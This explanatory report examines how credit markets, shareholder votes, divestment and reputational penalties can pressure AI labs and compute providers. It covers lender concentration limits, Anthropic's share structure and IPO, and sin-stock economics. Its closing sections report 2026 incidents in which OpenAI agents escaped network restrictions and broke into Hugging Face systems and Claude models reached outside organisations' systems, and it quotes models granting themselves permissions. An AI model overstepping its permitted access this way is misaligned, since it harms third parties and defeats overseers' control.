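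This case is unusually good evidence of what credit pressure can do, because the tenant changed while the site and developer stayed the same. The lenders' objection to Oracle changed who got the capacity but did not stop construction. It may not have kept the capacity from OpenAI either, because Microsoft is OpenAI's main cloud partner and could use the site to supply it. But the account relies on unnamed sources, and Microsoft might have been a strong candidate for the lease anyway.

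Some large banks stayed out of the Michigan project, so the developer, Related Digital, chose Bank of America to lead the financing, partly because it had less Oracle debt than other banks. Related also saw how hard it had become to place construction loans and decided to sell bonds, many of which the investment manager Pimco was set to buy.

Lenders got Oracle to change how it raised money. Oracle announced that it would cover its 2026 funding needs by selling roughly $50 billion of shares and bonds, and lenders then became more comfortable with its projects. Credit analysts at Morgan Stanley estimated that Oracle would need another $100 billion or more for 2027 and the first half of 2028. Oracle maintained that every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was on schedule.

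Pressure on a compute provider can therefore work when the demand is about its finances. The lenders had a direct interest in Oracle's ability to repay, could measure it from published accounts, and were hard to replace because so many had reached the same limit. Nobody in the case asked Oracle to make OpenAI change how it develops AI.

### Banks reduce their exposure in late 2026

By autumn, banks were worried about the whole AI industry as well as Oracle. AI-related shares fell sharply after the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections raised fears of tougher regulation. That week Bloomberg News reported that the Dutch bank ING was offering about a dozen data-centre loans for sale, worth some $500 million in total. Bids were due on 19 November, according to Reuters' *ING puts $500 million of data-center loans up for sale*.

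The French bank Société Générale was trying to sell $300 million of loans for the Texas and Wisconsin campuses that had caused trouble earlier. According to udn's *AI放款太集中、銀行開始降風險 星際之門在內資料中心貸款求售*, a Taiwanese summary of a Financial Times report, offers were above 90 per cent of face value. One person familiar with the matter saw this as a sign that banks were adjusting their portfolios rather than trying to escape bad debts.

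Banks often make such loans intending to sell them, a strategist at the Japanese bank SMBC told CNBC, according to wallstreet-online's *ING soll Käufer für 500 Millionen KI-Kredite suchen*. The amounts on offer were also small, at most $800 million between ING and Société Générale, compared with more than $56 billion raised for the two Vantage campuses and a third Oracle project in New Mexico.

Selling a loan does not take money away from the project either, because the buyer replaces the bank as lender. But a low sale price can make borrowing more expensive for the next project, because investors who can buy an existing loan cheaply will want a similar return on a new one.

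Anthropic ran into concentration limits too. Its $63 billion chip financing, which Broadcom partly guarantees, includes about $43.5 billion of senior debt, which is repaid first in a default. Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley were arranging the senior debt, and the investment firm Blackstone had committed to provide some of the riskier debt, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). udn reported that some major banks had withdrawn by November because they feared too much exposure to Anthropic. Their departure does not appear to have ended the financing, which was still due to trade on the bond market in the following months.

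Some lenders turned down an earlier Anthropic deal because the company resisted showing them detailed financial information, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. They had been considering part of $4.6 billion of notes that Broadcom did not guarantee. Borrowers normally disclose such financial information. If Anthropic could refuse, a lender that wanted to see safety test results would have had even less chance. Anthropic's public prospectus has since provided much of the missing financial information, but it does not give lenders access to the tests.

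Borrowing costs rose across the market and developers were finding it harder to borrow, although the market had not closed. Companies can bundle data-centre rents or loans into asset-backed securities, which investors buy in return for the payments. In the three months to November, investors wanted a yield 2.57 percentage points above that of US government bonds to buy five-year securities with a good credit rating, up from 1.95 points at the start of the year. Sales of data-centre securities, including those backed by commercial mortgages, fell 19.9 per cent in the latest three months compared with a year earlier, although the total for the year was slightly higher, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*.

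Banks have also bought credit insurance, which pays them part of their loss if a borrower defaults. Barclays bought it for its AI infrastructure loans, and HSBC looked into buying it. A bank typically insures 20 to 50 per cent of a loan and pays the insurer 50 to 70 per cent of what it expected to earn on that part.

Credit insurance can weaken the pressure that concentration limits put on a borrower. Suppose a bank lends $200 million and expects to earn $4 million a year from the loan. It insures 40 per cent of the loan and pays the insurer 60 per cent of the earnings on that part, or $960,000 a year. The bank still earns about $3 million a year and has only $120 million at risk. Depending on its rules, it may then be able to lend another $80 million to the same industry.

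Banks can get similar protection from investment funds through what they call a significant risk transfer. The loan stays with the bank, and the fund takes part of any loss in return for a regular payment. The Decoder quotes a fund manager who considers data-centre deals riskier than most such transfers, because so much of the lending goes to a few operators and because construction can fail or run over budget. Some loan agreements also forbid the bank from disclosing details to outsiders, which rules out certain ways of passing on the risk.

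On 13 November a leading US banking regulator warned that banks could lose money on the AI boom because of opaque funding arrangements, hardware that quickly loses value, and opposition to data-centre projects, as Hill (2026) reported. According to udn, the Bank of England was asking British banks for details of their data-centre loans, and the European Central Bank was planning its own inspections. Banks had been trying to sell their Oracle loans for months before November, so the regulators probably did not start the pull-back, but they may have given banks another reason to continue.

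### How local opposition becomes a credit risk

People who live near a planned data centre may object to its noise, water use or effect on electricity bills. A bank may not share those concerns, but it cares whether the building opens on time. If opponents persuade officials to refuse or delay a permit, the developer must keep paying interest with no rent coming in. On a $10 billion loan at 7 per cent, a six-month delay adds $350 million in interest. A long delay may also allow the tenant to leave, as Lambda's missed deadline could allow Anthropic to do.

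Lenders can protect themselves by withholding the loan until the permits are in place, charging more interest, or making the developer put in more of its own money. A barely profitable project may then no longer be worth building. Opponents can therefore affect a project's finances without contacting its lenders.

Attempts to ban data centres in one state can affect projects elsewhere. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a ban on new data centres of 20 megawatts or more, to last until November 2027. The governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a $550 million project at a former paper mill. The Decoder still treats the bill as a further risk for lenders, since a bank considering a loan for a 30-year building has to allow for a later legislature or governor enacting a ban. After the midterms, investors also feared that individual states would halt construction.

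The New Mexico project, Jupiter, shows how delays can reduce a loan's value. Oracle had given notice that power-permit delays beyond its control were affecting the site, and sellers expected to get only about 85 per cent of face value for the loans. ING's share was $25 million, so it would lose about $3.75 million at that price. The Texas and Wisconsin loans attracted offers above 90 per cent. Those loans also depended on Oracle, so the power problem explains the difference more easily than Oracle's finances do. It is unclear whether local opponents caused the permit delays.

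Developers can respond to this risk by changing their plans. The Hubbard campus will have its own gas-fired power station so that it does not have to wait for a grid connection. This makes the loan safer, but it may give neighbours new reasons to object. Other developers may choose places where people have less power to resist them. Local opposition puts pressure on compute providers over where and how they build, but it gives lenders no reason to make demands about what a lab trains there.

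### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

Lenders have the most influence over neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which need new loans to keep growing. Falling share prices also hurt neoclouds, because selling shares is their main alternative to borrowing. Three smaller data-centre operators, Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, each lost more than 14 per cent of their value after the midterms, which made it more expensive for them to raise money by selling shares.

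Morgan Stanley's analysts expected the big technology companies to generate enough cash for only about half of the $3 trillion they would spend on AI through 2028. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that by November 2026 the hyperscalers had sold $296 billion of bonds that year, more than the $250 billion Goldman Sachs had predicted.

Google, Microsoft and Meta could still borrow easily. The extra interest that investors wanted on hyperscalers' ten-year bonds rose by about half a percentage point during the year. On $296 billion of debt, that would add about $1.5 billion a year in interest. Such companies can afford this, and they can also delay some construction or pay for more of it from income.

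Bonds also give investors less say than a loan gives a bank. A hyperscaler usually borrows for its general needs, so the bondholders have no claim on a particular data centre and rarely receive reports about one. Thousands of investors may own the bonds, and an investor that dislikes the company's conduct will normally sell rather than negotiate.

A general credit shortage would therefore hurt neoclouds first and leave more of the market to hyperscalers, much as Crusoe's expansion went from Oracle to Microsoft. This could make AI labs more dependent on the companies that lenders can influence least.

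### Whether lenders could demand safety tests

Banks already attach social and environmental conditions to some loans. The best-known example is the Equator Principles, voluntary standards that ten banks launched in 2003 for financing large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. A member bank sorts each project by how much harm it could do. For those that could do more harm, the borrower has to assess the risks, consult the people affected and agree a plan to limit the damage. The bank writes the plan into the loan agreement, and for the riskiest projects an independent consultant checks whether the borrower is following it.

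A similar standard for AI could require the tenant of a data centre to let outside testers examine its most powerful models. A clause in CoreWeave's loan could serve as a template. It requires the borrower to make commercially reasonable efforts to get anyone who occupies its property to obey environmental law. A lender could ask the borrower to make the same efforts to get a lab to accept safety tests, and an independent consultant could confirm the results without showing them to the banks.

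The record of the Equator Principles is only modestly encouraging. Scholtens and Dam, in *Banking on the Equator* (2007), found that banks that had adopted the principles were larger and had better-rated social and environmental policies than other banks. But banks with such policies had more reason to join, and the comparison does not show that any project did less harm. A better test would compare similar projects with and without a member bank among their lenders.

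Several member banks helped finance the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States, which the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe opposed. After large protests, ING, the French bank BNP Paribas and the Norwegian bank DNB sold their shares of the loan in 2017. The sales did not stop the pipeline, which opened that June, but the controversy led the member banks to revise the principles.

The Equator Principles rely largely on local law in wealthy countries with strong legal systems. An AI standard built the same way would add little in the United States, which has no general law requiring the tests. Banks would have to agree on their own standard, and some of the most important ones might not want to. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, which have each helped arrange financing for CoreWeave or Anthropic, all left the Equator Principles in 2024. A bank might also have to show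 that the condition protects its loan, since *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Releases Preliminary Findings* (2025) criticised the nine largest national banks for restricting lawful industries.

Lenders have some financial reason to care about safety. If there were a 0.5 per cent chance each year of an accident that ruined a lab and lost its lenders 40 per cent of their money, the expected loss on a $3.1 billion loan would be $6.2 million a year. Outside tests that halved the chance of an accident would save the lenders $3.1 million a year. On a $63 billion financing, the saving would be $63 million a year, which might be enough to justify pressing the lab to accept the tests. But a guarantee such as Broadcom's would move part of that saving from the lenders to the guarantor, giving the guarantor more reason to ask for the tests.

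The penalty for breaking the condition would be hard to set. Demanding the whole loan back because a lab refused a test might bankrupt the compute provider and lose the lenders money, so the lab would doubt they would do it. A milder penalty might be too small. Raising the interest rate on $3.1 billion by a quarter of a point would cost CoreWeave $7.75 million a year, far less than it would lose by dropping a large customer.

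A lender has the most influence before it hands over the money. It can refuse the next instalment without ruining the provider, which needs the money to buy more chips for the lab. CoreWeave had only about four months to draw its $3.1 billion, so a lender would have had to agree the condition before signing and check it quickly. The tests would have to cover the lab's existing models, because any new model trained on the chips would appear only after the lenders had paid for them.

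As banks reach their limits, more of the debt is moving to the bond market, where the Equator Principles mostly do not apply. Large AI financings increasingly use Rule 144A, an American rule that lets companies sell debt to big institutions without a full public registration. This widens the pool of possible lenders, so a borrower that dislikes one bank's conditions can look for investors who do not ask for them. A safety condition would become part of such a deal only if the arranging banks included it before offering the debt for sale and enough investors accepted it.

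## Shareholder votes, share listings and divestment

Investors can vote at an AI company's annual meeting, sell its shares, or refuse to buy new ones when it wants to raise money. Voting shows managers what shareholders want. Selling moves shares to another investor, while refusing to buy new ones can leave the company with less to spend. The effect depends on who controls the votes and how many other investors are willing to buy.

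### What shareholders have asked for

Someone who has held enough shares in a listed American company for long enough can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Most such proposals are advisory, so the company may ignore even one that passes.

| Company and meeting | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2025 | Reports on data used for AI, and on how data centres affect its climate goals | Rejected |
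| Meta, May 2025 | Report on data used for AI | Rejected |
| Alphabet, June 2025 | Independent study of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.29% in favour |
| Alphabet, apparently June 2025 | Report on the risks of misusing data in AI | 12.37% in favour |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on how well it prevents customers from misusing its AI and cloud services | Rejected |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Oversight of AI written into a board charter; a separate request for a study of AI-generated misinformation | Both rejected |

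The Alphabet percentages come from *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* and an entry on advertising, both in a database run by PRI, an investor network backed by the United Nations. None of the requests in the table was to delay a model or let in outside testers.

Alphabet's shareholders rejected all 13 outside proposals in 2025, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*. In 2026 the board recommended voting against every outside proposal (Alphabet, 2026). One shareholder argued in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* that a written duty would assure investors that the board was overseeing the risks of AI. AI proposals returned to the ballot a year after the first defeats, which suggests that investors were still not satisfied.

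In June 2026, six months after shareholders rejected the proposal about customers, Microsoft promised the closer checks on national-security contracts described earlier. But employees and journalists had pressed for changes long before the vote, so the proposal may have added little pressure.

Meta resisted shareholder proposals on child safety for years. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child safety concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The shareholders had identified an expensive risk, but their votes had not persuaded Meta to deal with it.

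### How super-voting shares change the result

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares, held mostly by its founders, carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. This is called a dual-class structure, after the two classes that vote.

In June 2026 a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31 per cent support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have won 96 per cent without the Class B shares. If every Class B vote went against the proposal, these figures imply that Class B shares carried about two-thirds of the votes cast. The proposal would then have failed with about 32 per cent even if all the other votes had supported it. Alphabet's executive pay passed, although the same analysis finds that most of the unaffiliated voting power opposed it.

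The same adjustment makes support for the two AI requests look stronger. If Class B shares had the same weight in 2025 and all opposed both requests, then 12.37 per cent of the total vote was about 38 per cent of the outside vote, and 14.29 per cent was about 44 per cent. These rough estimates suggest that a large minority of outside shareholders wanted more information about Alphabet's AI.

The share structure also makes it harder to resubmit a proposal. Under SEC rules adopted in 2020, a company can leave out a repeated proposal if its latest vote was below 5 per cent after one vote, 15 per cent after two, or 25 per cent after three or more within five years. The founders' votes count towards the total, so at Alphabet a proposal without their support would need about 77 per cent of the outside vote to reach 25 per cent.

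Shareholders can also vote against directors, but holders of supervoting shares can outvote them here too. In 2025 Alphabet's co-founder Larry Page received 10.12 billion votes for his re-election and 2.38 billion against. If all of Alphabet's supervoting Class B shares were voted for him, well over half of the outside votes were against him.

Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, so he can defeat any proposal alone. Most independent shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have voted for proposals to give every share one vote, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The firm counted more than 175 shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in five years.

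Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, so outside shareholders could win a vote at either company. They would usually need support from the big index-fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, which have backed few social or environmental proposals in recent years.

### What Anthropic's listing revealed

Going public forces a lab to disclose much more. Anthropic had to publish audited accounts, its main contracts and the risks it considered important to investors. As a listed company, it must also report its results every quarter and promptly announce certain major events.

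Some of the risks concern safety directly. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic telling investors that its models had been observed "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". But thezvi complains that the prospectus mentions the danger to human survival only briefly and plays down what Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. The disclosure rules are meant to help people value the shares, so they do not require a lab to publish its safety tests or announce a training run in advance.

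Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about what it claims and to avoid precise safety promises it might later break.

### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes in turn.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share; together 49.9% on general matters |
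| F | A company run by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners | None on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of directors the Trust does not choose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four can decide the outcome. The founders also held about 1.7 billion Class A shares in September, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so their total share of the vote is higher than 50.1 per cent.

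The Trust is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial interest in the company. It chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal, but it cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Investors who wanted stricter safety testing could try to persuade the trustees, who could replace directors if the board refused to require it.

It is less clear who could overrule the Trust. Its designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that shareholders can check it by a supermajority vote, and that the required supermajority grows over time. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the Trust. From the published prospectus, thezvi concludes instead that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. If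 so, outside investors have much less say than under the original plan.

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. Shareholders will then be able to replace only some of the directors each year, so outside investors still will not gain full control when the founders leave.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, investors who hold at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue to enforce that duty. Almost any large fund would qualify. But the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so a lawsuit over a skipped safety test would be hard to win.

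This structure blocks pressure for more speed as well as for more safety. On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Public shareholders could not have stopped the delay, which he said was meant to meet a higher standard of safety and was not prompted by any particular incident.

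They may not have wanted to. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The article gives no reason for the rise, and the shares were already recovering from a steep fall, so investors may have been reacting to something else. Still, the rise fits poorly with the argument in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) that investors have bet on speed and will not let labs slow down. A six-week delay is a weak test of that argument, because investors might react very differently to a delay of a year.

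### Demand for the shares

Before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many as were on offer, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. The company then offered more shares and priced them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78.

Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that it had grown to 1.127 billion shares, including an extra allotment for the banks. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of the proceeds. Its private sale to suppliers and other technology companies brought in another $26 billion.

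Investors ordered seven times the roughly 825 million shares originally offered, or about 5.8 billion shares. That was five times the number finally sold, so a boycott could have removed about four-fifths of the demand and Anthropic would still have found buyers for every share. The true surplus was probably smaller, because investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of their order, and some might have refused to pay $83.

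### Why selling shares takes no money from the company

When a pension fund sells $1 billion of Alphabet shares, another investor pays for them, and Alphabet has as much money as before. In Anthropic's first week on the market, for example, its shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November, 11 per cent below the sale price, before reaching a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. The fall cost shareholders money, but Anthropic kept the $117.6 billion it had raised, minus fees.

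A lower share price can still hurt a company the next time it sells shares, because it must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. Economists call this a higher cost of capital, the yearly return that investors require to provide money. Divestment works, if at all, by raising that return enough to make some projects not worth doing.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimated the effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market as a whole, their result is approximately:

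increase in the cost of capital = P × g/(1 − g) × d × (1 − ρ²)

where:

- P is the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe government debt;
- g is the share of all invested wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold the targeted companies;
- d is those companies' share of the stock market;
- ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of the rest of the market.

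The term g/(1 − g) measures how many more of the unwanted shares everyone else must hold. If investors with 5 per cent of the wealth sell, the other 95 per cent must hold about 5.3 per cent more of them. These buyers want compensation for the extra risk. But if the targeted shares move closely with the rest of the market, the buyers can sell some similar shares and keep nearly the same risk as before, so they need little compensation. This is why the last term approaches zero as ρ approaches one.

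Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that the ethical investors of the time, who had about 2 per cent of stock-market wealth, affected the cost of capital by less than half a basis point, or 0.005 of a percentage point. To raise it by a full percentage point, such investors would have needed more than 80 per cent of all investable wealth. The two economists also could not detect any effect on companies' cost of capital when they joined or left an ethical share index.

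Suppose investors worried about AI sell their shares in every company that builds frontier models or rents out computing power for them. Assume that these companies make up 25 per cent of the market, that ρ is 0.85 and that P is 6 per cent a year.

| Share of wealth that sells (g) | Increase in cost of capital | Extra yearly return required on $100 billion of new shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.008 percentage points | $8 million |
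| 5% | 0.022 percentage points | $22 million |
| 20% | 0.10 percentage points | $104 million |
| 50% | 0.42 percentage points | $416 million |

A divestment movement holding five per cent of all wealth would be very large. It would add $22 million in costs, about what Anthropic spent on computing power every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. Existing owners, not the company, would bear this by giving up a slightly larger part of the company.

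The estimate would be higher for a young company with unusually volatile shares, because the effect in this model grows with the square of volatility. For shares twice as volatile as the market, the increase would be four times as large, but still only 0.09 percentage points if investors holding 5 per cent of wealth sold.

The main evidence for a bigger effect comes from alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, which many institutions avoid. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that these companies' shares returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares, which suggests a much higher cost of capital than the formula predicts. *Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) argued that other features of the companies, including high profitability, explain the difference. Tobacco companies also kept making cigarettes even though investors had avoided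 them for decades.

More expensive capital may even make a company behave worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2023), Hartzmark and Shue found that high-emission companies became dirtier when their capital became more expensive, while cheaper capital barely improved low-emission companies. A likely reason is that a firm short of money favours its existing methods, which bring in cash quickly, over cleaner ones that take years to pay off.

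An AI lab under financial pressure could similarly release models sooner and cut safety research that earns nothing. The comparison is imperfect because frontier training is also a huge investment that pays off later, and a lab short of money might have to do less of it. It is hard to predict whether the lab would cut safety research or training first.

### When refusing new money matters

Refusing to invest can have a much larger effect when a company needs money soon and only a few investors can supply it. OpenAI is closer to this position than Anthropic is. It has postponed its listing until at least 2027 and secured $11 billion of private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). The largest investors in a private funding round usually negotiate terms before they pay,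 whereas someone who buys shares on the stock market accepts the terms on offer.

Suppose a lab valued at $1.25 trillion wants $30 billion from ten investors. Two refuse unless it accepts outside safety tests, and the other eight will cover the shortfall only if the share price is 10 per cent lower. The lab must now sell about 2.7 per cent of itself instead of 2.4 per cent, which costs the existing owners around $3 billion. The tests cost $300 million in the earlier invented example, so the lab would do better to accept them. If the other eight were willing to pay the full price, the two investors' refusal would achieve nothing.

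Anthropic was much more vulnerable to this kind of pressure before its listing than after it. The new money plus what it held at the end of September comes to about $249 billion, before fees and later spending. That would cover the following year's compute commitments more than three times over, even without any revenue. thezvi expects Anthropic to need still more computing power, so it may later have to raise money again, which would give investors another opportunity to apply pressure.

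Neoclouds need outside money more often, and they sell shares when they cannot borrow enough. Investors could influence a neocloud's conduct by buying its shares only if it agreed to check its customers, but they probably could not influence the conduct of a frontier lab whose business the neocloud depends on.

### How large funds can succeed without winning a vote

A large shareholder can also ask for a private meeting, explain what it wants, and vote against particular directors if the company does not act. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examines 2,152 such requests that one investment manager made to American companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18 per cent succeeded. This shows that investors can change companies without a majority vote, although the requests concerned ordinary environmental, social and governance matters, and some companies may have been planning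 the change anyway.

A 2025 shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services failed, even though Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the company's biggest shareholders, had announced its support.

American fund managers have also become more cautious about pressing companies in private. In February 2025 SEC staff said that an investor with more than 5 per cent of a company might face much heavier reporting duties if it made its support for directors depend on a change in policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. They can still explain their views, but explicitly threatening to vote against directors now carries more risk.

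A fund is most likely to succeed with a request that is easy for the company to meet and for outsiders to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who inside a lab can stop the training or release of a model, and who outside the lab checks that decision. A satisfactory answer would include a person's name, a date, a number, and whether anyone had ever used or tested that power. A lab could publish this without revealing how its models work or slowing down.

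Directors at Amazon or Microsoft who refused such a request would have to consider the fund's vote at the next election. Anthropic's founders and the Trust would not, so the fund would have to persuade them the request was right or wait until the company needed more money.

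## When reputational damage changes conduct and when it does not

Customers, employees and lenders can punish an AI company without owning any of its shares, by refusing to buy, leaving for another employer or charging more interest. The resulting loss to the company, beyond any fines and damages, is called a reputational penalty. Research on other industries suggests that this penalty is often very large when a company cheats the people it trades with, and close to zero when it harms anyone else. Much of the harm that AI might do would fall on people who have never bought anything from an AI company.

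### What companies lose when they mislead investors

To estimate a reputational penalty, economists measure how far a company's shares fall when news of misconduct breaks, after allowing for movements in the whole market. They then subtract the fines and damages the company can expect to pay, and treat the rest as investors' estimate of the business it will lose.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applies this method to all 585 US federal enforcement actions for misreported accounts begun between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38 per cent of their market value when the news came out. Part of that fall only corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, so the paper subtracts that part too. For a company worth $1 billion before the news, the averages work out as follows:

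| Part of the fall | Share of the fall | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of the inflated price | 24.5% | $93 million |
| Expected legal penalties | 8.8% | $33 million |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $253 million |

The reputational loss was over 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties combined. It was greater at companies that relied on implicit contracts, the unwritten promises about quality or service that customers take on trust. Weaker evidence suggests it was also greater at companies that relied on debt. If the debt finding holds for AI, a scandal would hurt a neocloud more than a hyperscaler, because neoclouds rely more on debt.

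The subtraction can be wrong because it counts any loss the economists could not otherwise explain as lost reputation, including losses from investor panic. The sample also contains only companies that the authorities caught. Karpoff and colleagues estimate, on very rough assumptions, that the chance of getting caught is 40 per cent or more. A manager who expected a 40 per cent chance would treat the $253 million loss in the example as an expected cost of about $100 million.

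### Why polluters lost little more than their fines

The results for pollution were very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies' share losses were about as large as their legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputational damage.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, describes a study in which economists collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured share prices over two days around the first press report of each. The first report of an allegation cut the company's value by 1.69 per cent on average. In the 148 cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26 per cent of company value, but shares fell by only 0.62 per cent. When the economists left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, lost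 reputation made up about a fifth of the fall, but they could not distinguish that amount from zero. Shares fell further when the eventual fine was larger, whatever kind of harm the company had done.

Those cases predate social media and most ethical investing, so polluting might cost companies more today. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis on newer cases. Share prices fell by less than in the older cases, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant.

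Flammer (2013) argues instead that shareholders have come to care more about environmental harm. Exxon's shares fell about 6 per cent, from $44.50 on the day of its 1989 oil spill to $41.75 in April, and recovered by June. BP lost roughly half its market value within about two months of its 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Flammer accepts that BP's spill was worse and that the companies differ, but doubts that these differences explain such a large gap. But legal costs could explain much of it, since BP eventually paid more than $60 billion in fines, cleanup and compensation.

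Evidence from British finance suggests that reputational damage depends on whom a firm has harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied firms that the financial regulator had penalised. The regulator announced each case only once, together with the penalty, so the share price reacted to a single piece of news. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but only when the firm had harmed customers or investors. A 2011 version of the paper reported that a fine for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price.

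Self-protection probably explains the pattern. Customers who learn that a bank has cheated other customers have reason to fear the same treatment, and can avoid it by leaving. But they learn little about the quality of a factory's products from news that it has polluted a river, and the people downstream, who may be furious, have no business to take elsewhere. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and his co-authors concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, which the market does not punish.

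### Who suffers when an AI agent escapes

Between May and July 2026, AI agents got past network restrictions during training and tests at OpenAI. They broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, without any human directing the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

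By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These organisations were third parties in the sense used in the research above. Some may also have been OpenAI's customers, but that was not why the agents reached them.

A lab's customers could still take such an incident as a warning, because an agent that ignores its limits during a test might do the same inside their networks. Those who reasoned this way would have a selfish reason to leave, even though the victim was someone else. Revenue after the incidents roughly indicates how many left.

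### Revenue after the 2026 intrusions

| Measure | Before | After | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | About $6.7 billion, April to June | $10 billion, July to September | One unnamed person |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Roughly $50 billion, end of September | $50 billion, end of November | Unnamed people |
| ChatGPT's paying customers | Slightly fewer, second quarter | About 100 million, third quarter | Press accounts of an investor presentation |
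| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | About $11.6 billion, April to June | About $17 billion, July to September | Anthropic |

The two earlier quarterly revenue figures are calculated from growth rates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the number of paying customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the figures are better for tracking each company's growth than for comparing their sizes.

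OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 per cent in the quarter when the break-in became public. It may still have lost some sales because of the incident. If it lost 5 per cent of customers' spending, revenue without the incident would have been about $10.5 billion and growth about 58 per cent, and no outsider could have detected the difference. OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively during the year. It was competing with Anthropic, but the lower prices could also have kept some customers who would otherwise have left.

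The slowdown came later, in October and November, when OpenAI's annualised revenue (a yearly projection from current subscriptions and recent use) barely moved. It ended nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed the disappointing debut of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. In September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The two reports may use different measures, or one may be wrong, so neither supports a precise estimate.

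Anthropic's growth slowed too, from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter to around 47 per cent in the third. thezvi attributes this to models that users disliked, a strong new competitor from OpenAI, possible seasonal effects and problems with how one Claude model retained customers' data. These are one commentator's explanations, not measurements. But he does not list the break-ins, which, unlike the data problem, did not directly affect paying customers.

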